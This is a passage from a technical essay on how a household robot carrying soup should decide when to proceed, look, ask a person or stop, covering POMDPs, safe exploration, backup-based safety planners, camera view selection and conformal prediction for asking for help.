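The four-way comparison treats each choice as final, but a robot can combine them. Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 120 and p is 0.08. The expected loss is 9.6 for carrying on, 7.6 for asking, and 7.3 for looking and then stopping if there is an alarm. If the robot instead responds to an alarm by asking someone whether it is real, the expected loss falls to 7.1, because the robot usually sees a clear floor and doesn't have to ask.

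The usual mathematical model for such plans is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

- the possible states of the world, such as "basket in the hallway, robot at the kitchen door"
- the robot's actions, with their costs and the chances of each resulting state
- the possible observations, with the chance of each one in each state

The robot never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action and observation. In the hallway example the belief is the single number p. The lowest expected cost of finishing the task from a given belief is

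V(b) = min over actions a of [C(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

Here C(b, a) is the immediate cost of action a, P(o | b, a) is the probability of then observing o, and b′ is the revised belief. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the total cost of an action includes the cost of the best plan that can follow it. Looking is treated like any other action. It changes the belief but leaves the hallway as it was, and the robot chooses it when the improved belief lowers later costs by more than the immediate cost of looking.

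Planning several actions ahead can reveal value that a one-step calculation misses. Suppose the hallway is dark, and the robot can see whether it is clear only by switching on the light and then looking. A rule that considers one action at a time gives each action a value of zero, so the robot never finds out whether the hallway is clear. A POMDP can value the two actions together. A designer can also avoid the problem by defining "switch on the light and look" as one action.

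Exact solutions are impractical because the number of possible plans grows too quickly with their length. With four actions and two possible results after each, there are 4 one-step plans, 64 two-step plans, 16,384 three-step plans and more than a billion four-step plans. The number of states grows quickly too. Ten patches of floor and three doors, each in one of two conditions, give 8,192 combinations before counting the robot's position, and the belief must include a probability for each combination.

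No known method solves every POMDP in a reasonable time. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) credits Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) with proving that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

Robots therefore use approximations. According to the review *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), most test problems had fewer than 30 states until a solver based on random sampling handled one with 870. Many later solvers plan while the robot is working. They sample possible states from the current belief, simulate the possible results of different actions, and choose the first step of the best plan found before time runs out. The robot takes that step, then plans again from its new belief. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in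 Robotics* (2022) describes this as the favoured approach and lists accurate models of the robot's movements and sensors among the remaining difficulties. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) applies POMDP planning to a robot that looks for several objects in a home it has not mapped.

Sampling also has limits. Shani found that planning during execution was practically useless in many of the study's test problems because the robot had so many actions to choose from at each step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues judged exact planning intractable for conversations, so they looked only one step ahead. REVOIR still beat the alternatives they tried.

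One or two steps are probably enough for the soup robot. Adding the question after an alarm lowered the expected cost only from 7.3 to 7.1, and a modest error in p or in the cost of a collision would matter far more.

### Harm that the robot can't undo

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. The cost rule accounts for this difference only through the number someone has assigned to a collision.

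With p = 0.05 and a collision penalty of 60, the robot should carry on under this rule. Over 100 such trips it would hit something about five times, for a total penalty of 300, compared with 615 if it looked every time. Accepting about five collisions to avoid 100 looks may be reasonable for a robot carrying laundry. If each collision could scald someone, hardly anyone would accept that, so the collision penalty should be higher than 60.

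Raising the cost assigned to a collision helps up to a point. At p = 0.05, the robot looks when that cost is above 130 and asks on every trip when it is above 230. At a cost of 1,000, it looks or asks whenever p is above about 0.006. A designer who sets the cost very high to be safe will get a robot that checks almost every time, and people may then switch it off or ignore its questions.

Another approach is to limit the chance of a collision, then choose the action with the lowest cost within that limit. Suppose the designer allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a collision on any trip. The robot may then carry on only if p is no more than 0.01. It may look if p is no more than 0.10, because the camera misses one blockage in ten. Above that it has to ask, and above 0.70 it should stop, as before. At p = 0.05 this robot looks, even with the collision cost still at 60. The limit is easier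 to explain to a household than a cost of 130, but it is just as much a judgement. A robot that took the maximum allowed risk on every trip would still collide about once in every 100 trips.

Looking can cause irreversible harm. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies robots exploring hazardous places, where a robot may be destroyed on its way to an observation and so never make any later ones. In the hallway, the robot might have to swing the tray round a corner to see the floor. If this had a 2 per cent chance of causing a spill, with a penalty of 60, it would add about 1.2 to the expected penalty for looking. Looking would then have a higher expected penalty than asking at every value of p, so the robot should carry on when p is below 0.15 and ask when it is above.

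### When p is badly wrong

Small errors in p do little harm, because near a threshold the choices on either side lead to nearly the same loss. If the robot believes p is 0.12 when it is really 0.15, it carries on when it should have looked, and loses about 0.6.

Large errors matter more, and underestimating p is worse than overestimating it. If the robot estimates p at 0.05 when it is really 0.40, it carries on at an expected cost of 24, when asking would have cost 14. If it estimates p at 0.40 when it is really 0.05, it asks a needless question, which adds 4 to the expected cost. The next table gives the largest amount by which the expected cost of each choice can exceed that of the best choice, whatever the true value of p.

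| Choice | Largest possible loss | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 | The hallway is certainly blocked |
| Stop | 20 | The hallway is certainly clear |
| Look | 8 | The hallway is certainly blocked |
| Ask | 6 | The answer was certain either way |

So a robot with no usable estimate of p should ask, or look if there is nobody to ask. This is a good reason to check after a long absence or a change of household, when the old change rates may no longer apply. The argument depends on the answer being correct and on the camera working as well as the robot assumes. Shrote and colleagues' vision-language model missed a blue chair in two-thirds of the images that showed it. With a miss rate that high, looking would never be the best choice in this example.

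Pathak and Krishna's experiment shows how a sound rule can fail when the probability fed into it is meaningless. After a failure, their simulated robot could act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question added 3. The simulated person answered correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. Asking is better when the robot's accuracy is below 59 per cent. That threshold rises to 82 per cent if the penalty for a question is only 1 and falls to 24 per cent if it is 6, while at 10 asking is never worthwhile.

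Pathak and Krishna gave these costs to six open vision-language models, and none adjusted its behaviour properly. Three asked after every failure, whatever the cost of a question. Another asked after only 19 to 29 per cent of failures, even when that cost was low. The models' stated confidence was no help. On failed grasps, one model always reported a confidence of 50 out of 100. Another always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When told to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the break-even point, this second model asked only 11 per cent of the time, because it always put that chance at 100 per cent.

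These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often a model is right on past cases and using that figure in the decision. The soup robot, for example, would record how often the hallways it rated 5 per cent likely to be blocked were actually blocked. If 20 per cent of them were, the robot should correct its estimates before anyone adjusts the penalties used in the decision.

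### The case for carrying on

So far the argument has mostly favoured checking. There is also good evidence that a robot can reconsider too often.

Much of the evidence on when to reconsider a plan comes from the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and vanish as it moves. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) found that a committed agent, which replanned only when its target vanished, outscored agents that reconsidered more often. Replanning took time, and holes could vanish in the meantime.

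Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a richer version of the Tileworld, where the agent also had to keep itself fuelled and could choose among different kinds of goal. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was largest at moderate rates. It was not statistically significant at the slowest, where there was time to think anyway, or at the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

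These results don't apply directly to a stale map, because the Tileworld agents had perfect knowledge of the grid without any effort. They could replan when a target vanished because they knew it had vanished, whereas the soup robot would have to spend effort looking to find that out. Kinny and Georgeff's experiment measured what an agent loses by thinking again about known facts, and gives little evidence about what it loses by acting on outdated ones. A mistake in the Tileworld also wastes only a few moves, so a bold agent risks little.

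Even with perfect knowledge, fixed commitment to a plan isn't always best. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* compared a bold agent that never replanned midway, a cautious one that replanned before every step, and an adaptive one. The adaptive agent estimated how many holes, its possible targets, had appeared since it last chose one. It reconsidered if its current target was further away than the average distance across the grid divided by that number. For example, with an average distance of 10 and two new holes, it reconsidered if its target was more than 5 steps away.

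When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every rate of change, and the cautious agent beat the bold one when the world changed fast enough. When planning was slow, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one while making far fewer moves. These results support weighing the benefit of reconsidering each time, as the value of information does, rather than following a fixed bold or cautious policy.

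The test for whether to reconsider should be quick, or the robot will spend too much of its time on the test. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes reopening a decision only when a signal that takes almost no effort to assess points to a sufficiently valuable alternative. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, built something similar for a simulated robot that collected potato crisps from two rooms of a factory. Its navigation software continuously scored how adequate the current plan was, from 0 to 1. When the robot found the door to the first room closed, the score fell to 0. The only other way in was through a cluttered corridor, which scored 0.2, so the robot went to the second room first. Because it carried on until the score dropped, it wasted a drive to a closed door, which is acceptable when so little is at stake.

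Ghosh tested whether a robot should avoid places where its map is likely to be wrong. The planner penalised routes through areas where objects often move. This cut the expected disruptions by about 35 per cent over 28 simulated scenes. But when the robot drove the routes while objects moved, it had to replan only about 4 per cent less often, and it travelled 14 per cent further.

One reason for the gap is that the 35 per cent came from nearly the same formula the planner was minimising, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed. Ghosh also notes that a robot's ordinary steering and replanning already deal with objects that turn up ahead. A detailed record of which objects had moved in the past didn't help either, because a route passes many objects and their differences average out. A 14 per cent detour isn't worth taking to avoid one replan in 25, at least for a robot that can replan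 safely.

The best reason for carrying on is that a moving robot still has its camera on. The figure of 60p assumes that the robot drives into every obstacle. If it instead notices 80 per cent of them in time to stop, with no false alarms, the expected loss from carrying on falls from 60p to 28p, and carrying on is the best choice up to p = 0.61. Separate looks and questions would rarely be worthwhile for such a robot.

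The soup robot is less able to avoid obstacles because its tray hides part of the floor and the robot can't brake hard. If it notices only 20 per cent of obstacles in time, it should carry on only when p is at most 0.17, barely higher than the original threshold.

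## Moving cautiously while checking the map

A robot can notice more obstacles in time by driving more slowly. Suppose it always drives slowly enough to stop within the stretch of floor it can currently see is clear. An outdated map entry may then delay it, but won't make it hit a stationary object that its sensors detect. The robot still uses the old map to find the bedroom, but uses its sensors to check that the floor is clear.

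### A speed limit set by the view

A robot moving at speed v travels a distance vt while it reacts, where t is its reaction time, and then v²/(2a) while it brakes at a rate a. If it can see clear floor for a distance d ahead, it must keep to

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

Suppose the robot can see 0.5 m of clear floor, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It can travel at up to 0.74 m/s, a slow walking pace, and still stop within that 0.5 m. At that speed it covers 0.22 m before it starts to brake and 0.28 m while braking.

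Carrying soup lowers the robot's speed limit because it has to brake gently. During steady braking, the surface of the soup tilts with a slope of a/g, where a is the deceleration and g is 9.8 m/s². If the rim is 8 cm from the centre of the bowl and the soup is 1 cm below it, the soup reaches the rim at about 1.2 m/s². When braking starts suddenly, the soup can slosh about twice as high, so it can reach the rim at about 0.6 m/s². Braking at 0.5 m/s² leaves a small margin and lowers the speed limit to 0.57 m/s.

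People lower it much further, because they keep moving while the robot stops. If someone steps out and walks straight at the robot at speed u, they cover a distance of u(t + v/a) before it has stopped. The rule becomes

vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a) ≤ d

The table gives the resulting limits for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

| Clear floor in view | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 0.5 m/s², with soup | With soup and a person approaching at 1 m/s |
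|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.74 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.15 m/s | 0.86 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.72 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 0.59 m/s |

At 0.08 m/s, the robot takes about 12 seconds to travel a metre. That is too slow for crossing the whole house, but the robot could use the speeds in the last column near doorways and blind corners. If the doorway is less than 0.3 m away, no speed is low enough, because the person reaches the robot before it reacts.

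These limits also determine how much time the robot can save by looking. When it is carrying soup and nobody is nearby, seeing 2 m of floor instead of 0.5 m saves it nearly 5 seconds in a 5 m hallway. A two-second look that extends its view that far is therefore worth taking, even if the floor turns out to be clear.

Waiting a full second for a VLM to interpret each image also lowers the robot's speed limit, from 0.57 to 0.37 m/s with 0.5 m in view. The robot should therefore brake on depth readings, which are quicker to process, and use the VLM to identify the object.

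The tray makes the "free now" condition harder to meet. If it hides the nearest 40 cm of floor, the robot has to rely on what it saw there from further back. At 0.5 m/s, that observation is 0.8 seconds old by the time the robot reaches the spot. That is recent enough to rule out a laundry basket, but a cat could have walked into the space since then.

### Keeping a way back

A robot that can stop in time may still end up somewhere it can't leave. It might roll down a step it can't climb back up, or through a door that latches behind it. Safe exploration means gathering information while keeping a known way back to safety.

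Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into a formal condition. Let s₀ be a home position, such as the kitchen, and suppose someone may recall the robot at an unpredictable time T, when it is at s_T. An outward plan is safe at level δ if there is a single return plan π for which

E[P(reach s₀ from s_T by following π)] ≥ δ

E averages over both where the robot might be when the recall comes and what it believes the world might be like. If δ is 0.98, the robot may explore only where it expects to get home at least 98 times in 100.

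Requiring "a single return plan" is stricter than requiring that a way back exist. Suppose the door latches behind the robot and the room has two other exits. One leads back to the kitchen and the other down a step to a dead end, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A way back exists, but whichever exit the robot chooses, it has only a 50 per cent chance of getting home.

Averaging over the possible worlds before planning is also unsafe. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the only way back is permanently blocked. In an averaged model, each attempt to get through succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying always gets home eventually. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will the rest. Treating the attempts as independent is the same mistake as counting six misses from one viewpoint as six separate pieces of evidence.

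Checking whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter test that is easier to compute. It subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is unsure that a move will succeed. Every plan that passes is safe, but the test also rejects some safe plans. In their grid-world experiments, it overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

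They tried the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it could not leave. When it explored without considering the way back, it soon got stuck in one, after reducing the map's uncertainty by 3,214 units. With δ at 0.98 it reduced the uncertainty by 7,680 units, at 0.90 by 12,660, and at 0.70 by 35,975. When it had to be certain of getting back, it could not explore at all.

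So caution helped the rover learn more, though the results appear to come from single runs on one patch of ground. The best run also accepted a 30 per cent chance of never getting home, which would be far too high for a household robot. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its method starts from places known to be safe and expands outwards.

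### Planners that always hold a backup

A robot that has a return plan still has to drive at a reasonable speed. The usual way to guarantee safety is to plan only through space known to be free and to end every plan with a stop. Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) point out in *FASTER* that this makes robots slow, especially when much of the area is unknown. To stop at the end of a short plan, the robot has to slow down well before it gets there.

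FASTER makes two plans at every step. The first runs towards the goal, through unknown space if necessary. The second branches off a short way along the first and stops within space known to be free. If the robot reaches the branching point without finding a new pair of plans, it takes the branch and stops.

The stopping-distance rule still holds at the branching point, but the robot doesn't have to slow down for the edge of its view as long as that edge keeps moving forward. With this method, a drone flew through unknown cluttered spaces at up to 7.8 m/s, twice as fast as with the researchers' earlier methods, and a wheeled robot reached its top speed of 2 m/s.

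FASTER builds its map as the robot moves, so all of its free space was seen recently. To adapt the idea, a household robot would have to treat floor it last saw a week ago as unknown when it plans the backup, though it can still treat that floor as probably free when it plans the longer route. Old obstacles should stay on the map for both plans until the robot has good evidence that they are gone.

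*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three other planners that differ in how they decide when to switch to the backup. Two of them, Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper, test the same kind of path, in which the robot follows its normal plan for a time T_S and then switches to a backup manoeuvre. The path passes if it stays within the safe area throughout and ends somewhere the robot can safely remain.

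Model Predictive Shielding tests only one value of T_S, the time until the next update. Gatekeeper tests a range of values and picks the largest one that passes.

Suppose the soup robot is in a narrow hallway, someone is walking towards it, and its backup plan is to drive to the nearest refuge and wait there. It can get back to the kitchen if it turns round now, but not if it drives on for another tenth of a second. It could also reach an alcove ahead in three seconds, before the person gets there. Model Predictive Shielding tests only whether the robot could safely switch to its backup plan after a tenth of a second, and turns the robot back because it couldn't. Gatekeeper also tests switching after three seconds, which is safe, so it lets the robot continue to the alcove.

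Kim and colleagues point out that the three methods, to different degrees, may interrupt a plan that is safe without a backup, because they test safety by checking whether the backup would work. Gatekeeper reduces this problem, but only within the range of switching times it tests.

The latest switching time isn't always the best choice. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) lets designers choose the switching time according to whatever they want to minimize, so a robot carrying soup could use the backup with the gentlest braking. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) applies the approach to robots that move to gather information. Its method computes the backup first, with room for disturbances, and only then evaluates the paths the robot might take.

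### When the way back is stale

One objection is that the backup also relies on a map, which may become outdated. For example, someone may put a laundry basket down behind the robot while it drives to the bedroom.

The objection applies directly to the published guarantees. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, prove that a gatekeeper robot stays safe forever if it starts with one valid path. At each step it either finds a new path that passes the test or keeps the old one, which passed earlier. But they assume that the known safe area F only grows:

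F_k ⊂ F_{k+1}

where k counts the planning steps. They also assume that places which are safe stay safe. A basket on the return path breaks both assumptions. The old path passed the test when the floor was clear, and the proof gives no protection once it isn't.

Their method does deal with one kind of ageing. In their simulation, a drone without satellite positioning became less sure of its position as it flew, and corrected its estimate at visual landmarks. Each backup had to reach a landmark before the position error exceeded a fixed limit. A household robot could limit the age of its return path in the same way.

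The earlier laundry basket example, in which a basket appears about every 10 days and stays for half a day, shows what a reasonable limit might be. If the robot saw the way back clear 30 seconds ago, the chance that a basket now blocks it is about 1 in 29,000. The chance is 0.4 per cent after an hour and reaches 1 per cent after about 2.7 hours. So with δ at 0.99, the robot can rely on the route it has just driven throughout a soup delivery, but not after spending an afternoon in the bedroom.

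The calculation doesn't account for busy times, such as after dinner, or for people and pets, who are most likely to be standing behind the robot.

A short backup is therefore safer than a long one. Braking from 0.57 m/s takes 1.4 seconds, including reaction time, and uses only floor in front of the camera. Driving back to the kitchen may take 20 seconds over floor that the robot can no longer see. The relevant age of a sighting is its age when the robot reaches that patch of floor, so if the robot saw a patch 10 seconds ago and needs 20 seconds to drive there, the sighting will be 30 seconds old on arrival. Some robots still rely on long backups, such as Spot's automatic return, which retraces its recent route.

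A second refuge helps if the robot can check which one is open before it commits, or can try one and then the other. If the route to each refuge has a 5 per cent chance of being blocked, independently of the other, there is a 1 in 400 chance that both are blocked. If the robot has to choose blindly and can't turn round, the second route gives it no advantage.

### Choosing the next view

Driving slowly past a blind corner is safe but takes time, and a camera on an arm can often see round the corner first. Choosing where to point the camera is called next-best-view selection. Many systems choose the view that should reveal the most unmapped space or remove the most uncertainty, wherever that is.

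Qian and colleagues built a system in 2026 that gives more weight to uncertainty near the planned path. They tested it on a wheeled base with a robot arm, using one camera fixed to the base and another on the hand. For each possible hand-camera view, the software estimates

gain = Σ p(c) × [h(c) now − h(c) after the look]

Here c is a cell of the floor map, and p(c) is the probability that the robot is in that cell at a given moment, averaged over its planned drive. The spread of p(c) is greater for later parts of the path, to allow for tracking errors and replanning. The entropy of the cell, h(c), measures the uncertainty in the map's estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle.

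Near an object, that uncertainty comes from POCD's consistency score for the whole object. If the camera shows that one edge of a cabinet has shifted, uncertainty also rises for the cabinet's hidden parts, which makes them worth inspecting. Uncertainty also grows for objects and free floor that the robot hasn't seen for a long time.

Suppose looking around the bedroom corner would halve the variance there, and looking into the living room would cut the variance there to a tenth. If nothing else changes, the entropy falls by half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the variance shrinks, which is 0.35 for the corner and 1.15 for the living room. A camera guided by total uncertainty would turn to the living room. But if p(c) is 0.10 at the corner and 0.01 in the living room, weighting each reduction by p(c) gives 0.035 and 0.012, and a camera guided by these weighted values would turn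 to the corner.

Path weighting removes the worst distractions and is much easier to compute than the value of information. Unlike the value of information, though, it doesn't account for whether the answer would change the route.

The software considers ten views at a time, combining five directions with two reaches. To estimate the effect of a view, it simulates one result in which the object has moved and one in which it hasn't, then keeps whichever leaves less uncertainty. This makes the predicted gain optimistic, so it is better for ranking views than for deciding whether a view is worth taking.

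### Driving first, looking second

Pointing the hand camera can conflict with driving, since the arm and base move together. Qian and colleagues give driving strict priority. Their controller first finds the best motion for following the path, then finds the best motion for pointing the camera without increasing the path-following error.

The controller also limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Every part of the robot must satisfy

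rate of change of h ≥ −0.7h

where h is now the spare clearance, beyond a safety margin of 15 cm. With 0.5 m to spare, the robot can close the gap at no more than 0.35 m/s, and the limit falls as it gets closer.

This resembles the stopping-distance rule but covers only obstacles on the map. The robot could plan a path through space it had never seen and hit something there. The robot also wouldn't slow its base to give the camera more time. A robot carrying soup would also need the stricter rule, under which the driving task slows the base when the camera hasn't yet seen the floor ahead.

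Qian and colleagues compared five ways of aiming the hand camera in three cluttered real scenes. The robot drove three loops in each, starting with an empty map. The table shows how many loops it completed without a collision and, for the two harder scenes, how much of the truly occupied space was on its final map.

| Where the hand camera pointed | Loops completed | Occupied space found, L-shaped walls | Occupied space found, office |
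|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3 of 9 | 30.6% | 25.1% |
| At random | 3 of 9 | 30.4% | 58.3% |
| At the point the robot would reach in 8 seconds | 6 of 9 | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| At uncertain parts of the map | 3 of 9 | 28.4% | 37.9% |
| At uncertain parts of the map near the path | 9 of 9 | 73.0% | 70.0% |

All five methods completed the easy scene. In the harder ones, a camera guided by map uncertainty alone often looked outwards at the edges of the explored area, and the robot turned into obstacles it hadn't seen. Looking 8 seconds ahead along the path worked in the office, though with little clearance, but not around the L-shaped walls, where the corner hid what came next.

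The nine-out-of-nine result is less decisive than it looks. Any method that failed in a scene failed on all three loops there, so the test is closer to three trials than nine. A collision also wiped the map, which reduced how much occupied space the failing methods could record.

Path weighting also produced more phantom obstacles. In the scene with L-shaped walls, 71.4 per cent of the space it marked as occupied was actually occupied, compared with 89.9 to 97.6 per cent for the other methods. Qian and colleagues attribute this to sensor noise and drift in the robot's estimated position. Phantom obstacles may force a detour, which is usually better than a collision, but in a narrow hallway they could block the only route.

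The larger limitation is that nothing around the robot moved during these comparisons. The robot started without a map, so the tests show that it can find obstacles it has never seen, but not that it can correct an outdated map.

Two smaller tests did include changes. In a simulated corridor, the researchers shifted the boxes on one side before the second loop and the boxes on the other side before the third. Each time, the camera turned more towards the side that had changed, although the robot's path stayed much the same. One of the two boxes the researchers tracked had its position corrected. The other's score dropped, but not enough to trigger a correction.

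In a real office, the researchers moved a large shelf between the robot's four visits. The robot inspected the shelf, updated its map and changed its route, going around the outside when the shelf was close to a table and through the gap between them when it wasn't. Neither test compared the system with another way of aiming the camera, so the tests didn't measure how many collisions it would prevent after a change.

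### Keeping further from things that may have moved

A robot can also give doubtful objects more room. *Closing the Perception-Action Loop for Semantically Safe Navigation in Semi-Static Environments* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) bases the required distance on the kind of object and its consistency score, c. With the paper's settings, the robot's centre had to stay at least 0.25/c metres from something likely to stay put, such as a wall, and 0.5/c metres from something likely to move.

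For a movable object, the distance is 0.56 m at a score of 0.9 and 1 m at a score of 0.5. These distances include the robot's radius, which was 0.25 m.

The researchers sent a real robot through a narrow gap between a drawer unit on wheels and one with a flat base. An ordinary controller got stuck because noise kept shifting the edge of the area it had to avoid. A second controller, with smoother limits but no information about the objects, drove down the middle. The full system kept closer to the flat-based unit, leaving more room beside the one that might roll.

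In another demonstration, someone pushed a drawer unit as the robot approached. As the unit's score fell, the robot had to avoid a larger area around it and steered away. When the score dropped below 0.4, the software remapped the unit in its new place with a high score. The area shrank and the robot returned to its route. These demonstrations did not include a count of how often the method succeeded.

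Keeping the extra distance is hard in a house. A chair that needs 1 m of clearance would block a hallway 1 m wide, even if the chair hadn't moved. But in simulation, the score of an unmoved drawer unit rose as the robot approached and observed it more, and the area to avoid shrank. A soup robot could therefore approach a chair with a low score slowly, observe it from a safe distance, and pass once the score had recovered.

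### Choosing which furniture to inspect

When it has no soup to deliver, the robot can check its map more widely. Bao and colleagues designed PBD-AG to visit pieces of furniture one at a time and record the smaller objects on them. It chooses the next piece by

0.8 × uncertainty + 0.2 × nearness

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The nearness score falls to zero at 8 m, so being close can make up for an uncertainty score up to 0.25 lower.

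The uncertainty score combines six sources of doubt about a piece of furniture. Its identity counts for 30 per cent and its existence for 20 per cent. Its position and the amount of confirming evidence count for 15 per cent each. The age of the last observation and doubt about what the piece stands on or belongs to count for 10 per cent each.

The robot then chooses a viewpoint, preferring one about 0.9 m from the furniture with a clear view, a short drive and space around it. A viewpoint that misses a tenth of the surface is penalized as much as one that requires 5 m of extra driving. If no viewpoint is reachable, the robot goes to the next piece of furniture and tries again later.

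This method is better for completing a map than for keeping it up to date. Once the robot has inspected a table successfully, the table leaves the queue, so the scheduler does not send the robot back even when the record is a week old. Bao and colleagues say that paired tests support their inspection order, but their main paper gives no figures for this. Their published results cover mapping and memory. In nine simulated runs that included these inspections, the F1 score for small objects averaged 0.71, with 0.88 in a bedroom and 0.55 in a home with restricted viewpoints.

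Bogenberger and colleagues send their robot back to objects it has already mapped. An object's priority rises as its consistency score falls to about 0.44, then declines as the score falls further, so that the robot doesn't spend all its time on objects that keep moving. A low score also widens the area the robot searches around the object's old position. To avoid criss-crossing the house, the robot samples several possible destinations according to these priorities and drives to the nearest.

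## Asking a person

When a look won't settle whether the hallway is clear, the soup robot can ask someone. The earlier cost comparison favoured asking over a wide range of doubt, but it assumed a correct answer every time. For a real question to be worth asking, four things have to be true:

1. The person knows the answer.
2. The robot can reach the person.
3. The answer arrives in time.
4. The robot asks rarely enough that people keep answering well.

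Even a small error rate can rule out asking a person. With the same costs as before, if the person is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time, at least one of carrying on, looking or stopping has a lower expected cost than asking, whatever the chance of a blockage.

### What the person can know

A robot may be unsure what its owner wants, or unsure where things are. If the owner says "put the soup on the table" and the bedroom has two tables, the owner knows which one they meant. But the owner may not know whether there is a laundry basket in the hallway, especially after a day in bed.

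A person's knowledge of the hallway goes out of date, just as the robot's map does. In the earlier laundry basket example, the chance that a basket now blocks the hallway is 2.4 per cent given that someone saw it clear eight hours ago, compared with about 5 per cent given only the robot's week-old map. So the person's memory may well be better than the map, but the robot should ask both whether the hallway was clear and when they were last there.

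The system planned by da Silva Barros and colleagues mostly separates the two kinds of doubt. But their mug-collecting robot may also ask the user whether the room has any more mugs, which helps only if the user has kept track of them.

When the robot has a good picture of a place but can't interpret it, a person can help without knowing the house. For example, Shrote and colleagues' VLM overlooked a chair in plain view, and a person shown the same pictures could have corrected it. But the person sees only what the camera captured, so a photograph doesn't help if the basket is round a corner.

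Even a trained helper can get a clear question wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi stopped near a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the assistant replied "No". The taxi then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

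Robotaxi companies have said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the school bus as a reason to doubt this. A household robot also needs to reject dangerous advice, and its own sensors can help. If someone says the hallway is clear but the depth camera shows an object on the floor, the robot should rely on the camera.

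### Reaching someone in time

In a home, the person the robot needs to ask may be asleep, out, or in the shower away from their phone. Suppose they know the answer 90 per cent of the time, the robot can reach them 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of replies come in time for the robot to use them. If these conditions are independent, the robot gets a useful answer to about 65 per cent of its questions.

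A company can improve those odds by employing remote assistants, as the robotaxi companies do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The companies that gave Senator Markey's office their delays reported averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The office warned that slow connections could leave an assistant giving advice based on an outdated view of the scene.

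A half-second delay hardly matters once the robot has stopped to ask, since a person needs longer than that just to look at a picture. The wait for someone to become free can be far longer. If a reply takes five minutes, it describes the hallway as it was five minutes ago, which is recent enough for a basket but not for a child or a cat that may have moved since.

### Conformal prediction

A robot could ask a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold, such as 80 per cent, is unreliable because a model's stated confidence can be meaningless, as Pathak and Krishna found. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from past examples, so that errors stay below a chosen rate if new cases resemble the old ones.

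Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use it for robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability of each answer letter as that option's score. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.

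To set the threshold, the researchers collect N example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example they compute

κ = 1 − (score of the correct option)

which is large when the model gave the correct option a low score. If ε is the error rate they will accept, they sort the κ values from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

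Suppose the designer accepts errors in 20 per cent of cases and has nine examples. The model's scores for the correct options were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest κ is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. Now the owner tells the soup robot to "put it on the table":

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside table | 0.50 | Yes |
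| Folding table | 0.35 | Yes |
| Desk | 0.08 | No |
| Dressing table | 0.04 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "The bedside table or the folding table?" If the owner had said "the table by my bed" and the bedside table had scored 0.90, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

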